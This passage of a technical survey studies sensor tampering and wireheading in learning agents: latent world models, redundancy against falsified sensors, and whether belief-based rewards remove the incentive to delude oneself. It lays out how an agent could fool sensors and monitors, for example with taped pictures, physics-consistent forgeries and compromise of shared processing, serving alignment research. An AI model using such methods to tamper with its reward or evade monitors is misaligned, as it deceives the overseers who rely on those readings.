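$$\gamma_{\text{rep}} = \lambda_{\min}(R) - \lambda_{\max}(R)^2$$

Here $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues. The first term is the predictability of the least predictable direction in the hidden state. The second is an upper limit on the predictability of any curved feature, such as the square of a variable. If the margin is positive, an encoder always scores worse when it replaces a true variable with a curved feature of another. For the camera and diamond whose frame-to-frame correlations were 0.99 and 0.95, with no actions, the eigenvalues are the squares of those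 correlations, about 0.980 and 0.903. The margin is $0.903 - 0.980^2 \approx -0.06$, so the theorem offers no guarantee.

The transition margin measures how much the actions vary once the state is known:

$$\rho_{\text{tr}} = \lambda_{\min}\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Cov}(a_t \mid z_t)]\big)$$

This is the variance in the direction of action the agent explores least. It falls to zero if the agent neglects even one kind of movement.

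Theorem 1 says that if both margins are positive, and the predictor is continuous and flexible enough, every encoder and predictor that minimize the loss satisfy

$$h(g(z)) = Qz, \qquad F(y, a) = QAQ^{\top} y + QBa$$

for some rotation or reflection $Q$. The model has then learned the state and the average effect of every action, in rotated coordinates.

The proof resembles the one without actions. For any encoder, the best predictor gives the average next latent state, so minimizing the loss means making the latent state as predictable as possible. If $\tau$ is the part of the latent state's total variance $d$ that comes from linear terms, its predictability is at most

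$$\mathrm{tr}(R) - \gamma_{\text{rep}}\,(d - \tau)$$

If the margin is positive, the maximum requires $\tau = d$, so the encoder must be linear, and the Gaussian constraint restricts it to a rotation or reflection. The predictor must then be right almost everywhere in the data. A positive transition margin spreads the data over every combination of state and action, and the predictor is continuous, so it must be right everywhere.

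The theorem doesn't assume that the learner knows the world is linear. The learner predicts an action's effect correctly only because Gaussian exploration, given unlimited data, eventually tries something arbitrarily close to that action. If the agent can tamper with its camera by putting a picture in front of the lens, the guarantee covers that action because the agent has already tried it or something very close to it.

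Without exploration, an agent may be unable to learn how its actions affect its sensors. Suppose 90% of a camera's offset $z$ carries over from each step to the next, and a motor adds half of whatever push $a$ the agent chooses, so that on average $z' = 0.9z + 0.5a$. If the agent always chooses $a = -z$, the offset shrinks on average to 40% of its value at each step. A model in which pushes do nothing and the offset shrinks by itself fits the data equally well. An agent with that model would believe that it had no control over its camera.

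A little exploration removes the ambiguity in principle but leaves the answer fragile. Theorem 3 shows how fragile. Zhang, Guan and colleagues take the correct predictor and add an error in the least explored direction. They write $\mu(z)$ for the agent's average action in state $z$, and add $D(a - \mu(z))$ to the prediction, where

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{\delta}{\rho_{\text{tr}}}}\; u v^{\top}$$

Here $v$ is the least explored direction of action and $u$ is any direction in the latent space, both of length 1. Under the agent's usual behavior, the action varies by only $\rho_{\text{tr}}$ along $v$, so the added error costs $\delta$. If the agent instead varies its actions with variance 1 in every direction, the same error costs

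$$\frac{\delta}{\rho_{\text{tr}}}$$

For example, if the agent mixes a fixed response to the state with random exploration of standard deviation $\sigma$, then $\rho_{\text{tr}} = \sigma^2$. At $\sigma = 0.2$, the error can be 25 times larger for the broader range of actions, and at $\sigma = 0.01$ it can be 10,000 times larger. At $\sigma = 0$, two predictors can agree perfectly on the agent's usual behavior and still disagree about everything else. The theorem shows that such amplification is possible, but not that training will produce it. A network with suitable built-in biases may do much better.

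The experiments used two hidden variables, two action variables and four invertible observation maps, one of which twisted the plane into a spiral. For each setting, Zhang, Guan and colleagues trained five pairs of networks on 100,000 transitions. They first kept exploration at full strength and varied the representation margin from −0.26 to 0.24. State and transition errors fell smoothly as the margin rose from negative to positive, so a positive margin is sufficient but not necessary for good recovery.

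Next they held the observation map and the effects of actions constant and raised $\sigma$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The representation margin stayed between 0.118 and 0.140. At $\sigma = 0$, the models predicted the agent's usual actions accurately but made large errors on actions drawn from a wider distribution (standard deviation 2). More exploration (higher $\sigma$) reduced those errors, while the error in the representation stayed low throughout. A planner used each model to choose among 210 six-step plans for reaching a goal. With too little exploration, the chosen plans could end far from where the model predicted, but ample exploration nearly eliminated the error at the goal.

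This is clean evidence that exploration matters, although the worlds were small and closely matched the theorem's assumptions. Sandilya and colleagues tested a more realistic system, a simulated two-legged robot. They changed its walking commands and compared the model's predicted response over one second with the simulator's. The model correctly predicted the direction and much of the timing, but underestimated the immediate effect. The altered commands lay within the range of the training data, so the test provides little evidence about new kinds of actions.

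Covering the lens with an opaque picture puts coverage and invertibility in conflict. If the agent never does this, every image stays informative, but its data don't determine what covering the lens would do. If the agent tries it, its data include the action, but the frames it records with the picture in place no longer determine the state. Sliding the camera avoids the conflict because the walls stay in view, and swapping two colors in the image would avoid it too. The theorem can therefore apply to tampering that preserves information, as long as the agent tries it, but it can't apply to the opaque picture whether or not the agent tries it.

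A designer could arrange the practice in advance, much as Hibbard's agent tries its switches during a training phase with a separate utility function. The robot could hold pictures in front of its camera during supervised sessions. This would supply the missing data, but it would also teach the robot how to tamper with its camera. The designer would have to think of every method, because a robot that has practised with pictures may still have no data about unplugging a cable.

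### Is the camera part of the state?

Most definitions of a world model, such as the one in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), contain a fixed observation map. Tampering fits such a definition if the state includes both the task's features, $S_t$, and the condition of the sensors, $\Theta_t$ (the notation is from Everitt and colleagues). The map then stays fixed, and tampering is an intervention on the hidden variable $\Theta_t$. If the state includes only $S_t$, tampering replaces one observation map with another. Both descriptions give the same images, but different theorems apply to each.

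Under the first description, tampering resembles the interventions in causal representation learning. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2024) describes interventions in time-series research as changing how the target variables evolve from one step to the next, while all other variables keep their default dynamics. The learner can then find the untouched variables by looking for the part of the latent state whose transition rule stays the same. Running the motor on the rail changes the rule for the camera's offset but not the rule for the diamond's position, so comparing steps with and without the motor helps to separate the two.

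This is the most promising way of using tampering as data, but it requires more than a log of actions. The encoder must be invertible, which rules out the opaque picture. The tampering must also not affect the diamond. If the robot's elbow knocks the shelf whenever it reaches for the camera, both variables change together and the comparison doesn't separate them. If the picture never comes off, a model in which taping creates a real diamond also fits, so the learner could identify the diamond, rather than the lens, as the target of the intervention.

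The second description is natural when the sensors never changed during training. If the camera stood still in every session, an encoder could find the diamond by its place in the image and ignore the walls. If the camera later slides ten centimetres to the left, the diamond's latent position moves ten centimetres to the right, although the diamond hasn't moved. Researchers call this measurement shift, because the world behaves as before and only the way of measuring it differs. An encoder $f$ trained on observations $g(z)$ now receives $g'(z)$, and nothing in its training determines whether $f(g'(z))$ will still track the diamond.

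A learner could allow the map to change at every step, but it would then need some other constraint. For any invertible function $h_t$,

$$g_t(z_t) = (g_t \circ h_t^{-1})\big(h_t(z_t)\big)$$

so a different map applied to a different state produces exactly the same image. If both the map and the dynamics could change freely, the learner could explain every movement in the image as a movement of the camera.

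In *Where Latents Belong and How They Flow*, Li, Zhang and Zheng (2026) prove that, for maps that change over time, it is possible to recover which groups of sensor readings express each hidden variable, whether the past influences it and whether it influences the future. The groups must be known, such as each participant's remarks in a meeting. Among other conditions, the full set of readings must determine the state at every step, the data must vary enough, and the learned model must not use more links than the true one.

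A robot with a camera and a scale under the diamond's shelf fits this framework well. Normally the diamond affects both sensors, but with a picture over the lens it affects only the scale, and the learned pattern of links would show the difference. If the camera is the only sensor, covering it leaves the diamond with no link to any reading, a case the theorem excludes. The theorem also recovers the variables only up to a reordering that may differ from one time step to the next, so a designer who attached a reward to the third coordinate would need further reason to believe that it still represented the diamond a step later.

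### Do trained models find the state at all?

These theorems concern models that fit unlimited data perfectly. In *Understanding the limits of latent world models*, Rodrigo Gonzalez Laiz and Steffen Schneider tested what three kinds of trained model learn in simple simulations of a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart (CartPole) and a two-jointed arm. DreamerV3 learns partly by reconstructing its observations and partly from reward. TD-MPC2 also learns from reward but doesn't reconstruct its observations. LeWM learns only by predicting its own future latent states, and a separate planner uses it after training.

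Their main measure, latent rollout consistency (LRC), checks whether a model's predictions agree with its own later view of events. The model encodes the beginning of an episode, then predicts $H$ steps ahead from the recorded actions, without receiving any further observations. This gives a predicted latent state $\hat z_H$. The encoder then processes what really happened and gives $z_H$. Over many episodes,

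$$\mathrm{LRC}(H) = 1 - \frac{\sum \|z_H - \hat z_H\|^2}{\sum \|z_H - \bar z_H\|^2}$$

where $\bar z_H$ is the average of $z_H$ over all episodes. A score of 100% means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the model did no better than always predicting the average. Since a model can score well with a latent state that contains almost no information, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also trained separate networks to decode the true positions and velocities from the latent state.

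High reward was poor evidence of accurate dynamics. On CartPole, TD-MPC2 earned a reward of 878 and had an LRC of 83.4% at 30 steps when it received the true state. A version that received single images, with the true velocities added to its encoder, earned 865, but its LRC at 30 steps was only 5%. A high LRC also did not guarantee high reward. LeWM, trained on short sequences of images, had an LRC of 96.7% at ten steps but earned only 151, compared with 757 when it received the true state. Ten steps last a fraction of a second, much less time than it takes to swing the pole up.

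For the models trained on reward, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the task permits shortcuts, or that the parts of the network that choose actions make up for errors in the explicit predictions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) makes a related theoretical point. To act optimally on goals about hidden states, an agent must know the probabilities that govern those states, even if it observes nothing. It doesn't need to know them if its goals concern only its observations.

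Part of the trouble with images was that a single frame doesn't show velocity. Across the main experiments, decoding errors for positions were mostly between 0 and 7% of the errors from a control network trained on shuffled answers, while those for velocities were between 3 and 22%. When TD-MPC2 and LeWM received one frame at a time, the velocity error rose to about 130%, so the latent state was useless for estimating velocity. Supplying the true velocities raised TD-MPC2's ten-step LRC with three frames from 29.6% to 80.8%, but did not improve DreamerV3.

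Velocity is a much easier hidden variable to infer than a taped picture. It affects nearly every later frame, and two or three frames are enough to estimate it. The loose picture may not affect the view for many steps. If models trained on images still estimate velocity imperfectly, we have little reason to expect them to infer the condition of the lens without help.

In another experiment, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave the models CartPole's true state after passing it through up to three layers of invertible scrambling, which loses no information. LeWM solved the task with zero or one layer but failed with two or three. Its error in decoding positions was about 0.5% with one layer and more than 1.5% with two. So even when a perfect encoder exists, ordinary training may not find a good enough one. The study covers three types of model in deterministic worlds, and they present the results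 as counterexamples, not as proof that all latent world models fail in this way.

No agent in these experiments could alter its own sensors. Chen and colleagues removed information with a fixed map, Zhang, Guan and colleagues varied exploration while keeping each map fixed, Sandilya and colleagues changed a robot's walking commands, and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's simulated camera never moved. The results are relevant to whether a model could tell tampering from real change, but none of them tests it directly. A direct test could use a simulated room where the agent can fetch a diamond or cover its lens, and collect pairs of episodes that end in the same image for different reasons. The simulator would record the true cause of each image. A decoder trained on the latent state could then show whether the model distinguishes the two cases, and repeating the training with tampering absent,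 rare or common would show how much tampering the model must see in training to do so.

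## How many independent sensors does it take to expose a false one?

If the robot's camera shows a diamond and the scale under the shelf reads zero, at least one of them must be wrong. Control theorists have worked out the limits of this kind of cross-checking, because attackers can falsify the sensor readings of factories, power grids and cars. In the field of secure state estimation, they study when a system's state can be recovered even though some of its sensors report false values.

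### Sparse observability

Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, consider a linear system with $p$ sensors:

$$s_{t+1} = A s_t + B a_t, \qquad o_t = C s_t + e_t$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ describe how the state evolves and how it responds to actions, and each row of $C$ describes one sensor. The vector $e_t$ contains the falsifications. Its entries are zero for good sensors, but for up to $k$ others they can take any value at any time. The estimator has no information about which sensors are false, except that the set stays the same. It is given $A$, $B$, $C$ and the actions, so it can subtract the actions' effects from the readings.

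A system is observable if a long enough run of true readings determines its initial state. The lamp on the turning wheel is observable from its height alone. A system is $k$-sparse observable if it stays observable no matter which $k$ sensors are removed. Shoukry and Tabuada proved that, without noise, the readings determine the state despite $k$ false sensors if and only if the system is $2k$-sparse observable.

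The proof is short. Stack a run of readings into one long list, and write $\mathcal{O}s$ for the list that true sensors would produce from the initial state $s$. Suppose two different states $s$ and $s'$ both explain the readings, with falsifications $E$ and $E'$ that each involve at most $k$ sensors. Then

$$\mathcal{O}s + E = \mathcal{O}s' + E' \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathcal{O}(s - s') = E' - E$$

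The right side is zero except on sensors that are false in one explanation or the other, and there are at most $2k$ of those. The remaining sensors give the same readings from $s$ as from $s'$, so the system is not observable from them alone, which contradicts the assumption.

For the other direction, suppose that removing a particular set of $2k$ sensors leaves the rest unable to distinguish $s$ from $s'$. We can divide the removed sensors into two groups of $k$. An attacker can make the first group give the readings for $s'$ when the true state is $s$, or make the second group give the readings for $s$ when the true state is $s'$. The complete set of readings is the same in both cases, so no method can tell them apart.

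### Counting thermometers

Suppose a room's temperature is steady and its thermometers are exact unless somebody has tampered with them. One thermometer reads 20 degrees and another reads 25. One of them must be false, but it could be either. If a third thermometer reads 20 and at most one of the three is false, the room is at 20, because a temperature of 25 would require two false readings.

In general, it takes $k+1$ thermometers to detect that some are false when up to $k$ may be, and $2k+1$ to recover the temperature. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) connects these conditions to error-correcting codes, which also need more redundancy to correct an error than to detect one. Recovery fails if half or more of the thermometers may be false. For example, if up to two of four thermometers may be false, readings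 of 20, 20, 25 and 25 leave it unclear whether the temperature is 20 or 25, as with the original pair.

Even then, the readings limit the possibilities. If one thermometer reads 20, another reads 25, and at most one is false, the room is at either 20 or 25. A heater that only has to keep the pipes from freezing can run at a setting that is safe at both temperatures. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) studies what a controller can guarantee in this kind of situation.

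Whether an agent can recover a quantity despite false sensors depends on how many of its sensors respond to that quantity, not on how many it has in total. Suppose a house has five thermometers in the kitchen and two in the cellar, and the two rooms' temperatures don't affect each other. If one cellar thermometer is false, the kitchen thermometers can't help show which one, because they carry no information about the cellar. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026), a survey, gives the general condition for tolerating $k$ false sensors: any difference between two states must eventually show up in more than $2k$ sensors. By the same reasoning, a robot that has to recover the position of a diamond despite one false sensor needs at least three sensors that respond to the diamond.

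Real thermometers are also noisy, so good ones disagree slightly and a simple majority vote no longer works. Mishra and colleagues instead run a Kalman filter, the standard estimator for noisy linear systems, on every subset of $p-k$ sensors. They accept a subset if its readings stay close enough to the estimate computed from them over a long period. The average error is then almost as low as an estimator could guarantee if it knew which sensors were false. But 20 sensors with up to 5 false ones have 15,504 such subsets. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2014) reduces the search with a logic solver that rules out many combinations at once.

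### Forgeries that obey the physics

Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, ask which attacks no monitor could notice. Their answer is that an attack is undetectable if it produces the same readings as an untouched system that started in some other state:

$$o(s_1, \text{attack}, t) = o(s_2, \text{no attack}, t) \quad \text{for all } t$$

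A cup of tea might lose a tenth of its excess temperature over the room at every step. If that excess starts at 10 degrees and a single thermometer measures it, the first three true readings are 10, 9 and 8.1. If an attacker adds 5, 4.5 and 4.05, the thermometer reports 15, 13.5 and 12.15. A cup that started 15 degrees above the room would give exactly these readings, so no monitor that relies only on this thermometer can detect the attack.

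A cruder attacker who adds 5 at every step produces 15, 14 and 13.1, and no cup in this example cools like that. With only one thermometer, a monitor can detect this by comparing readings over time, but not by checking each reading separately. If the falsification is known to be constant, the monitor can also calculate the real excess. The drop from 15 to 14 is a tenth of that excess, so the excess is 10.

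This calculation works only because the tea cools. *Sparsity in control problems* explains that a constant falsification can be impossible to separate from the state when part of the state stays constant by itself. The room with one camera and a permanent picture is such a case, because the diamond also stays where it is.

An attacker can also change the world and the sensor readings together. In one example from Pasqualetti and colleagues, the attacker steals water from a reservoir and alters the measurements to hide the theft. The robot's equivalent would be to remove the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera.

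A monitor could try a test signal, such as moving the camera slightly and checking that the image shifts. This exposes a recording or a taped picture. But Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that, in a linear system, test signals don't eliminate undetectable attacks. The system's response to the test adds to everything else the sensors report, so an attacker can add a forgery to the live readings and leave the response intact, without knowing what the test was. A camera isn't linear, so software that draws a diamond into the live image would have to move the diamond whenever the camera moves, which makes the forgery harder but not impossible. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) points out that this type of test requires more than access to measurements. In this case, the monitor also needs control of a motor.

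### Learning from suspect data

All these results assume that the estimator is given $A$, $B$ and $C$, but a learning agent has to learn the rules from data that may already contain false readings. If a thermometer has read five degrees too high since it was installed, its readings give a learner no evidence that it ever worked differently.

Yan, Markovsky and Lygeros (2025), in *Secure Data Reconstruction*, use recorded data in place of an explicit model. They cut a reference record of actions and readings into overlapping windows and make each window a column of a matrix. If the record is varied enough, every possible run of the linear system is a weighted sum of these columns. When a new run arrives with up to $k$ false entries, their basic algorithm leaves out $k$ entries at a time until the others fit such a sum. It recovers the true run if the matrix keeps its rank when any $2k$ rows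 are removed, which is the same condition in terms of data.

The reference record must be free of attacks, because it is the algorithm's only information about how the system behaves. *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* (2025) also trains only on unattacked data, although its attackers can later switch to different sensors at every step.

Shinohara, Johansson and Sandberg (2025), in *Detection and Identification of Sensor Attacks Using Partially Attack-Free Data*, need only a long enough stretch of the record to be free of attacks. They can then identify the attacks even if all the other data are false. They can get past the limit of one half because their system has no noise and they know its inputs. Anyone who knows the rules and the state at one time can calculate what every later reading should be. If the thermometer in the tea had been accurate for the first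 step and the cooling rate was known, a jump from 10 to 13.5 would have exposed the attack. In a world with chance in it, this protection weakens, because somebody pouring in more hot tea could also cause the jump.

A designer can often provide a clean period, for example by supervising the robot's first weeks. This also gets around part of the problem with untried actions, because a model of how the camera and scale normally agree can detect a disagreement even if its training data included no pictures placed over the lens. But the model can't distinguish tampering from something new in the world. For example, a hollow replica of the diamond would also make the two sensors disagree, even if both were working perfectly.

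Kim and Lavaei (2026), in *Defense Filters for Robust Learning of Partially Observed Dynamical Systems*, do not need a known clean period. They assume that attacks strike at random times, with a probability below one half at each step, and they recover how the system responds to inputs, up to a linear transformation. The estimate is guaranteed to be accurate only if the attack probability is also below $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ measures how much of a disturbance survives each step. For the tea, $\rho$ is 0.9, so the attack probability must be below 0.1.

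The main difficulty in applying this to sensor tampering is that Kim and Lavaei's attacks change the state, as if somebody were pouring hot water into the cup, and leave the thermometer alone. Kim and Lavaei also assume that the observation map $C$ is known. *Kalman Filtering with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) considers false observations, and uses redundancy over time instead of extra sensors. But it assumes that each observation is independently corrupted with some probability, whereas an agent that tampers for reward will choose the moments when tampering increases its reward.

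Most of this theory concerns linear systems. *Sparsity in control problems* lists noise and nonlinear systems as open problems for estimators that update with every new reading, even when the falsification is constant. A robot that learns from camera images has to deal with both noise and nonlinearity.

### The agent's own log

A robot that holds a flame to the second thermometer has information that the thermometers don't provide. If it also knows how the flame affects the reading, it can ignore the 25 and conclude that the room is at 20. An estimator that knows which $k$ sensors are false can discard them, so it needs only $k$-sparse observability. The number of thermometers needed then falls from $2k+1$ to $k+1$.

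With extra sensors, the model can also learn what the flame does. If two thermometers stay at 20 while the heated one jumps to 25, the simplest explanation is that the flame changed a reading and left the room as it was. With a single thermometer, a model in which flames heat the whole room would fit equally well. A world model can thus learn to tell tampering from real change using observations and actions alone, as long as the agent tampers with one sensor at a time and the others stay accurate.

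A person monitoring the robot may have only the readings. If two thermometers read 20 and 25, the robot would know which one was false, but the monitor wouldn't. Access to the robot's commands would help. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that detectors that use discrepancies in a system's inputs are more capable than those that use discrepancies in its outputs. The monitor would need a record of commands that the robot can't edit.

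The robot's second advantage over its monitor is its model of the system. Weerakkody and Sinopoli (2016), in *A Moving Target Approach for Identifying Malicious Sensors in Control Systems*, observe that an attacker needs such a model to make an unidentifiable attack, and propose changing the dynamics over time to deny attackers that knowledge. A learning agent acquires the model through ordinary training. The better it predicts its camera and its scale, the better it can work out which false readings would agree with each other.

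### When one agent can reach every sensor

The theorems take $k$ as given. A small $k$ is a reasonable assumption if attackers have limited access or if sensors fail by accident. Suppose each of three thermometers has a 1% chance of being faulty, independently of the others. The chance that two or more are faulty is then about 0.03%, and they would also have to agree on the same wrong temperature to win a vote. These odds don't apply if an agent gains by falsifying two thermometers and can reach both, because it will falsify both and make them agree.

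Using sensors of different kinds makes tampering harder. A robot could falsify the camera's image with a picture, but it would also need a stone of the right weight on the scale at the same time, and the image and the weight would have to match. That may be enough to stop a robot that finds tampering only by trial and error, since it gets no reward for falsifying one sensor. But a robot that plans with an accurate model can find the combination without first discovering it by chance.

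Different kinds of sensors may still share a weak point. Shoukry and colleagues list three places where attackers can falsify readings: the software that processes them, the network that carries them, and the sensor or its surroundings. An attacker who fools a camera with a picture must still fool a scale with a stone and a thermometer with a flame. But if all three send their readings through the same computer, an attacker who controls it can change all the readings together, so under the theorem the three sensors are no better than one.

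A delusion box is the extreme case, since it rewrites every channel at once. Then $k = p$, and the theorems give no guarantee, because removing all the sensors leaves nothing to observe. More cameras wouldn't help if their signals also passed through the box. The agent could still rely for a while on its log and its model, as Hibbard's agent does during its blind steps.

Some forgeries need no access to the sensors. A piece of glass with the same shape and weight as a diamond would give the same readings on the camera and the scale. Adding more cameras and scales would not help, because all of them would be working correctly and there would be no false sensor to outvote. Exposing the forgery takes a sensor that measures a different property, such as how quickly the stone conducts heat, which jewellers' testers use to distinguish diamond from glass.

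It also matters whether anyone knows which sensors the agent can reach. Suppose ten thermometers lie on the robot's workbench and an eleventh hangs behind locked glass, on a separate cable. If the robot warms all ten to 25 degrees, a majority vote gives 25. A designer who knows the robot can't open the lock will trust the eleventh, and could use it to check the robot's reward.

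## Does a reward on a learned latent state collapse into a reward on observations?

If an agent can reach all its sensors, extra sensors won't protect a goal that depends on their readings. Hibbard's alternative was to reward what the model infers instead of what the sensors show. There is a short argument that this makes no difference:

1. An encoder computes the latent state from the agent's history.
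2. A reward on the latent state is therefore a function of the history.
3. An agent whose utility is a function of its observations has an incentive to delude itself.
4. An agent with a reward on its latent state therefore has the same incentive.

The first two steps are sound. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on world models, describes how the Dreamer family of agents computes each latent state from the previous latent state, the previous action and the new observation. Each latent state is therefore a function of the whole history of actions and observations. Dreamer draws part of the latent state at random, but the sampling adds no information about the world. The latent state also depends on the encoder's weights, which change with further training. This causes a separate problem, discussed below.

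The argument fails at the step from histories to observations. A history also contains the agent's actions, but the claim about delusion covers only functions of observations.

### What the record of actions adds

Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent scores its latest reward reading, and their goal-seeking agent applies a test to its sequence of observations. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that neither utility function includes the agent's actions. The functions therefore can't account for the agent blinding itself, so Hibbard expects both agents to choose delusion.

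In the earlier example of a room with one camera, the agent can fetch a real diamond or tape a picture of one over the lens, and either action could change an empty view into a view of a diamond. Suppose the picture falls off with probability 0.1 per step, and the designer gives a reward only when a diamond has stayed in view for thirty steps. A picture left alone would stay up that long only about 4% of the time. But the agent can tape up a new picture at every step, which produces the same observations as a real diamond. A reward function that also took the agent's actions as input could withhold the reward in that case.

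Everitt and colleagues prove a general form of this point (their Claim 7): if some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, then some history-based reward function avoids the tampering problem. The full record of actions and observations shows whether the agent has followed that policy so far, so the function can give reward only while the agent keeps following it. In their grid of rocks and diamonds, where special tiles add fake objects to the agent's view, such a function would give reward only if the agent took one step up, then one step right, and then stopped. It would give no reward for visiting the tile that adds fake diamonds.

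This refutes the third step as a claim about all functions of the history. But as Everitt and colleagues note, it is not much use to a designer, because anyone who can write down the right policy could program the agent to follow it. A designer needs a function that recognises success however the agent achieves it.

Making utility depend on actions as well as observations doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid delusion. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent has such a utility function, and it still uses the delusion box. Their knowledge-seeking agent's utility also depends on the whole history, but that agent doesn't consistently use the box. So whether an agent has an incentive to delude itself depends on the particular function of the history.

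### Fetching and taping under three designs

Suppose the room is empty and the lens is clear. The agent takes one action, receives one new image $o$, and then gets its reward. Fetching produces a diamond with probability 0.6, and taping always puts the picture over the lens. If $o_0$ is the first, empty image and $\phi$ is the encoder, an action $a$ is worth

$$V(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\; R\big(\phi(o_0, a, o)\big)$$

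The table gives this value for three rewards, each of which pays 1 for a diamond as the design represents it and 0 otherwise.

| What the reward depends on | Fetch | Tape |
|---|---|---|
| The current image | 0.6 | 1 |
| A belief state that tracks the picture | 0.6 | 0 |
| A belief state that merges the picture with a real diamond | 0.6 | 1 |

Fetching has an expected reward of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 in all three designs, so only the expected reward for taping differs. If the reward depends on the image, taping is certain to earn 1. If the belief state tracks the picture, the history "empty, tape, diamond in view" leads to a belief that the room is still empty, so taping earns 0 and the agent prefers to fetch. If the belief state doesn't distinguish the picture from a real diamond, the agent prefers to tape, as it would with a reward on the image.

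The collapse argument is therefore right about some latent rewards and wrong about others. A reward on $\phi(h)$ can treat two histories differently only if $\phi$ does. Even a well-trained model can have the merged belief state, since that state predicts every image perfectly when the picture never comes off.

A model may also be only partly wrong. Suppose it assigns probability $q$ to the diamond being real after the agent has taped up the picture. The expected reward for taping is then $q$, so the agent prefers taping to fetching when $q$ is above 0.6, the probability that fetching succeeds. If fetching succeeded only 10% of the time, the agent would prefer taping for any $q$ above 0.1. The model therefore has to be more accurate about forgeries when the honest task is harder.

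The history still contains the information that the merged belief state lost. A designer could reward a diamond in view only if it first appeared right after a fetch. This reward gives fetching a value of 0.6 and taping a value of 0, without using a belief state. It works because the designer thought of taping and fetching as separate actions, which is harder when both are sequences of small arm movements. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the best reward functions may use both the history and the belief state.

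### Rewards for believing

A reward on a belief state looks suspicious even when the model is accurate, because the agent seems to gain by becoming convinced of good news. Kaelbling et al. (1998) discuss this in *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, the standard treatment of planning with belief states. Their reward for taking action $a$ with belief state $b$ is the average

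$$\rho(b, a) = \sum_s b(s)\, R(s, a)$$

"Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains" acknowledges that an agent rewarded according to its belief state $b$ "appears to be rewarded for merely believing that it is in good states". The paper answers that the agent computes $b$ from a correct model of the world, so $b$ gives the true probability of each state, and the reward $\rho$ calculated from $b$ is the true expected reward.

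The rule for updating beliefs shows why this leaves nothing to gain from self-deception. Before acting, the agent doesn't know which observation it will receive. Averaging the updated belief $b'$ over all the possible observations gives

$$\sum_o P(o \mid b, a)\, b'(s') = \sum_o p(o \mid s') \sum_s p(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s) = \sum_s p(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

since the probabilities $p(o \mid s')$ add up to 1. The observation map has dropped out. On average, the agent will believe in a diamond exactly as strongly as its action makes a diamond probable, and changing what the camera shows can't raise that average. If the agent fetches with a clear lens, its belief jumps to 1 with probability 0.6 and to 0 otherwise. If it fetches behind a picture, its belief stays at 0.6. The average is the same.

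This protection requires a reward that is linear in the probabilities, as in Kaelbling et al.'s formula. Suppose instead that the agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it is more than 50% confident that there is a diamond. The model is correct, the picture never comes off, and the agent can act twice. If it fetches twice with a clear lens, it ends up with both a diamond and the reward 84% of the time. If it tapes the picture over the lens and then fetches, it is 60% confident whatever happens, so it always gets the reward. The agent therefore covers its camera, even though its model represents the picture perfectly and the chance of a real diamond falls from 84% to 60%.

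A stricter threshold reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With a 95% threshold, the agent could tape the picture over the lens and then fetch four times, which would make it 97.4% confident and guarantee the reward. Five fetches with a clear lens would earn the reward 99.0% of the time, so the agent still gains one percentage point by covering the lens. Rewarding only complete certainty would stop this particular trick, because nothing that happens behind the picture can make the agent certain, but few real agents can be completely certain of anything.

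A goal over states can also collapse completely. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter consider an agent that starts out unsure what its utility function is and treats its reward signal as evidence. When it observes reward $r$ in state $s$, it rules out every utility function that assigns $s$ a different value. Writing $C(u \mid s, r)$ for the probability it then gives to utility function $u$,

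$$\sum_u C(u \mid s, r)\, u(s) = r$$

The agent scores states, but its score always equals the reward it observes. It therefore values every action exactly as a reward-seeking agent would.

In their chess example, such an agent gives probability 2/3 to a utility function under which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to one under which losing is worth 1. A neutral result is worth 0 under both. The agent's best plan is to lose the game and rig its sensor to report a reward of 1. It would then be certain that losing was good, so it values this plan at 1, compared with 0 for a neutral result.

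To fix this, Everitt and Hutter restrict the agent to consistency-preserving actions. An action qualifies if, in every state it might lead to, the agent's model of its sensors gives each reward the same probability as its beliefs about its utility function do. The rigged sensor fails this test because it is certain to report 1, while the agent's beliefs about utility give that reward a probability of only 1/3. No permitted action changes what the agent expects to believe about its goal. Losing is then worth $\tfrac23 \times (-1) + \tfrac13 \times 1 = -\tfrac13$, so the agent prefers the neutral result.

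They also ran a small simulation with 20 states, each a combination of one of five conditions of the world and one of four conditions of the reward sensor. The reward-seeking agent always chose a state in which the sensor reported the maximum of 3. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with an undistorted sensor. The designers gave both agents the list of states, so the test didn't involve a learned latent state. The restricted agent also needed two states that the designers knew to be free of delusion to work out its initial beliefs about utility.

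### What Everitt and colleagues claim for belief-based rewards

Everitt and colleagues analyse Hibbard's proposal with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it can affect. An agent can have an incentive to influence a variable for its effect on the reward only if a path of arrows runs from one of the agent's actions, through that variable, to a reward. Such a path doesn't prove that the incentive exists, because the influence along an arrow may be zero.

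Claim 6 applies this to a standard reward-maximising agent. A path runs from the agent's action to the condition of its sensors, then to its next observation, and then to the reward, so the agent may have an incentive to tamper with the input to its reward function. It does have that incentive in the grid of rocks and diamonds.

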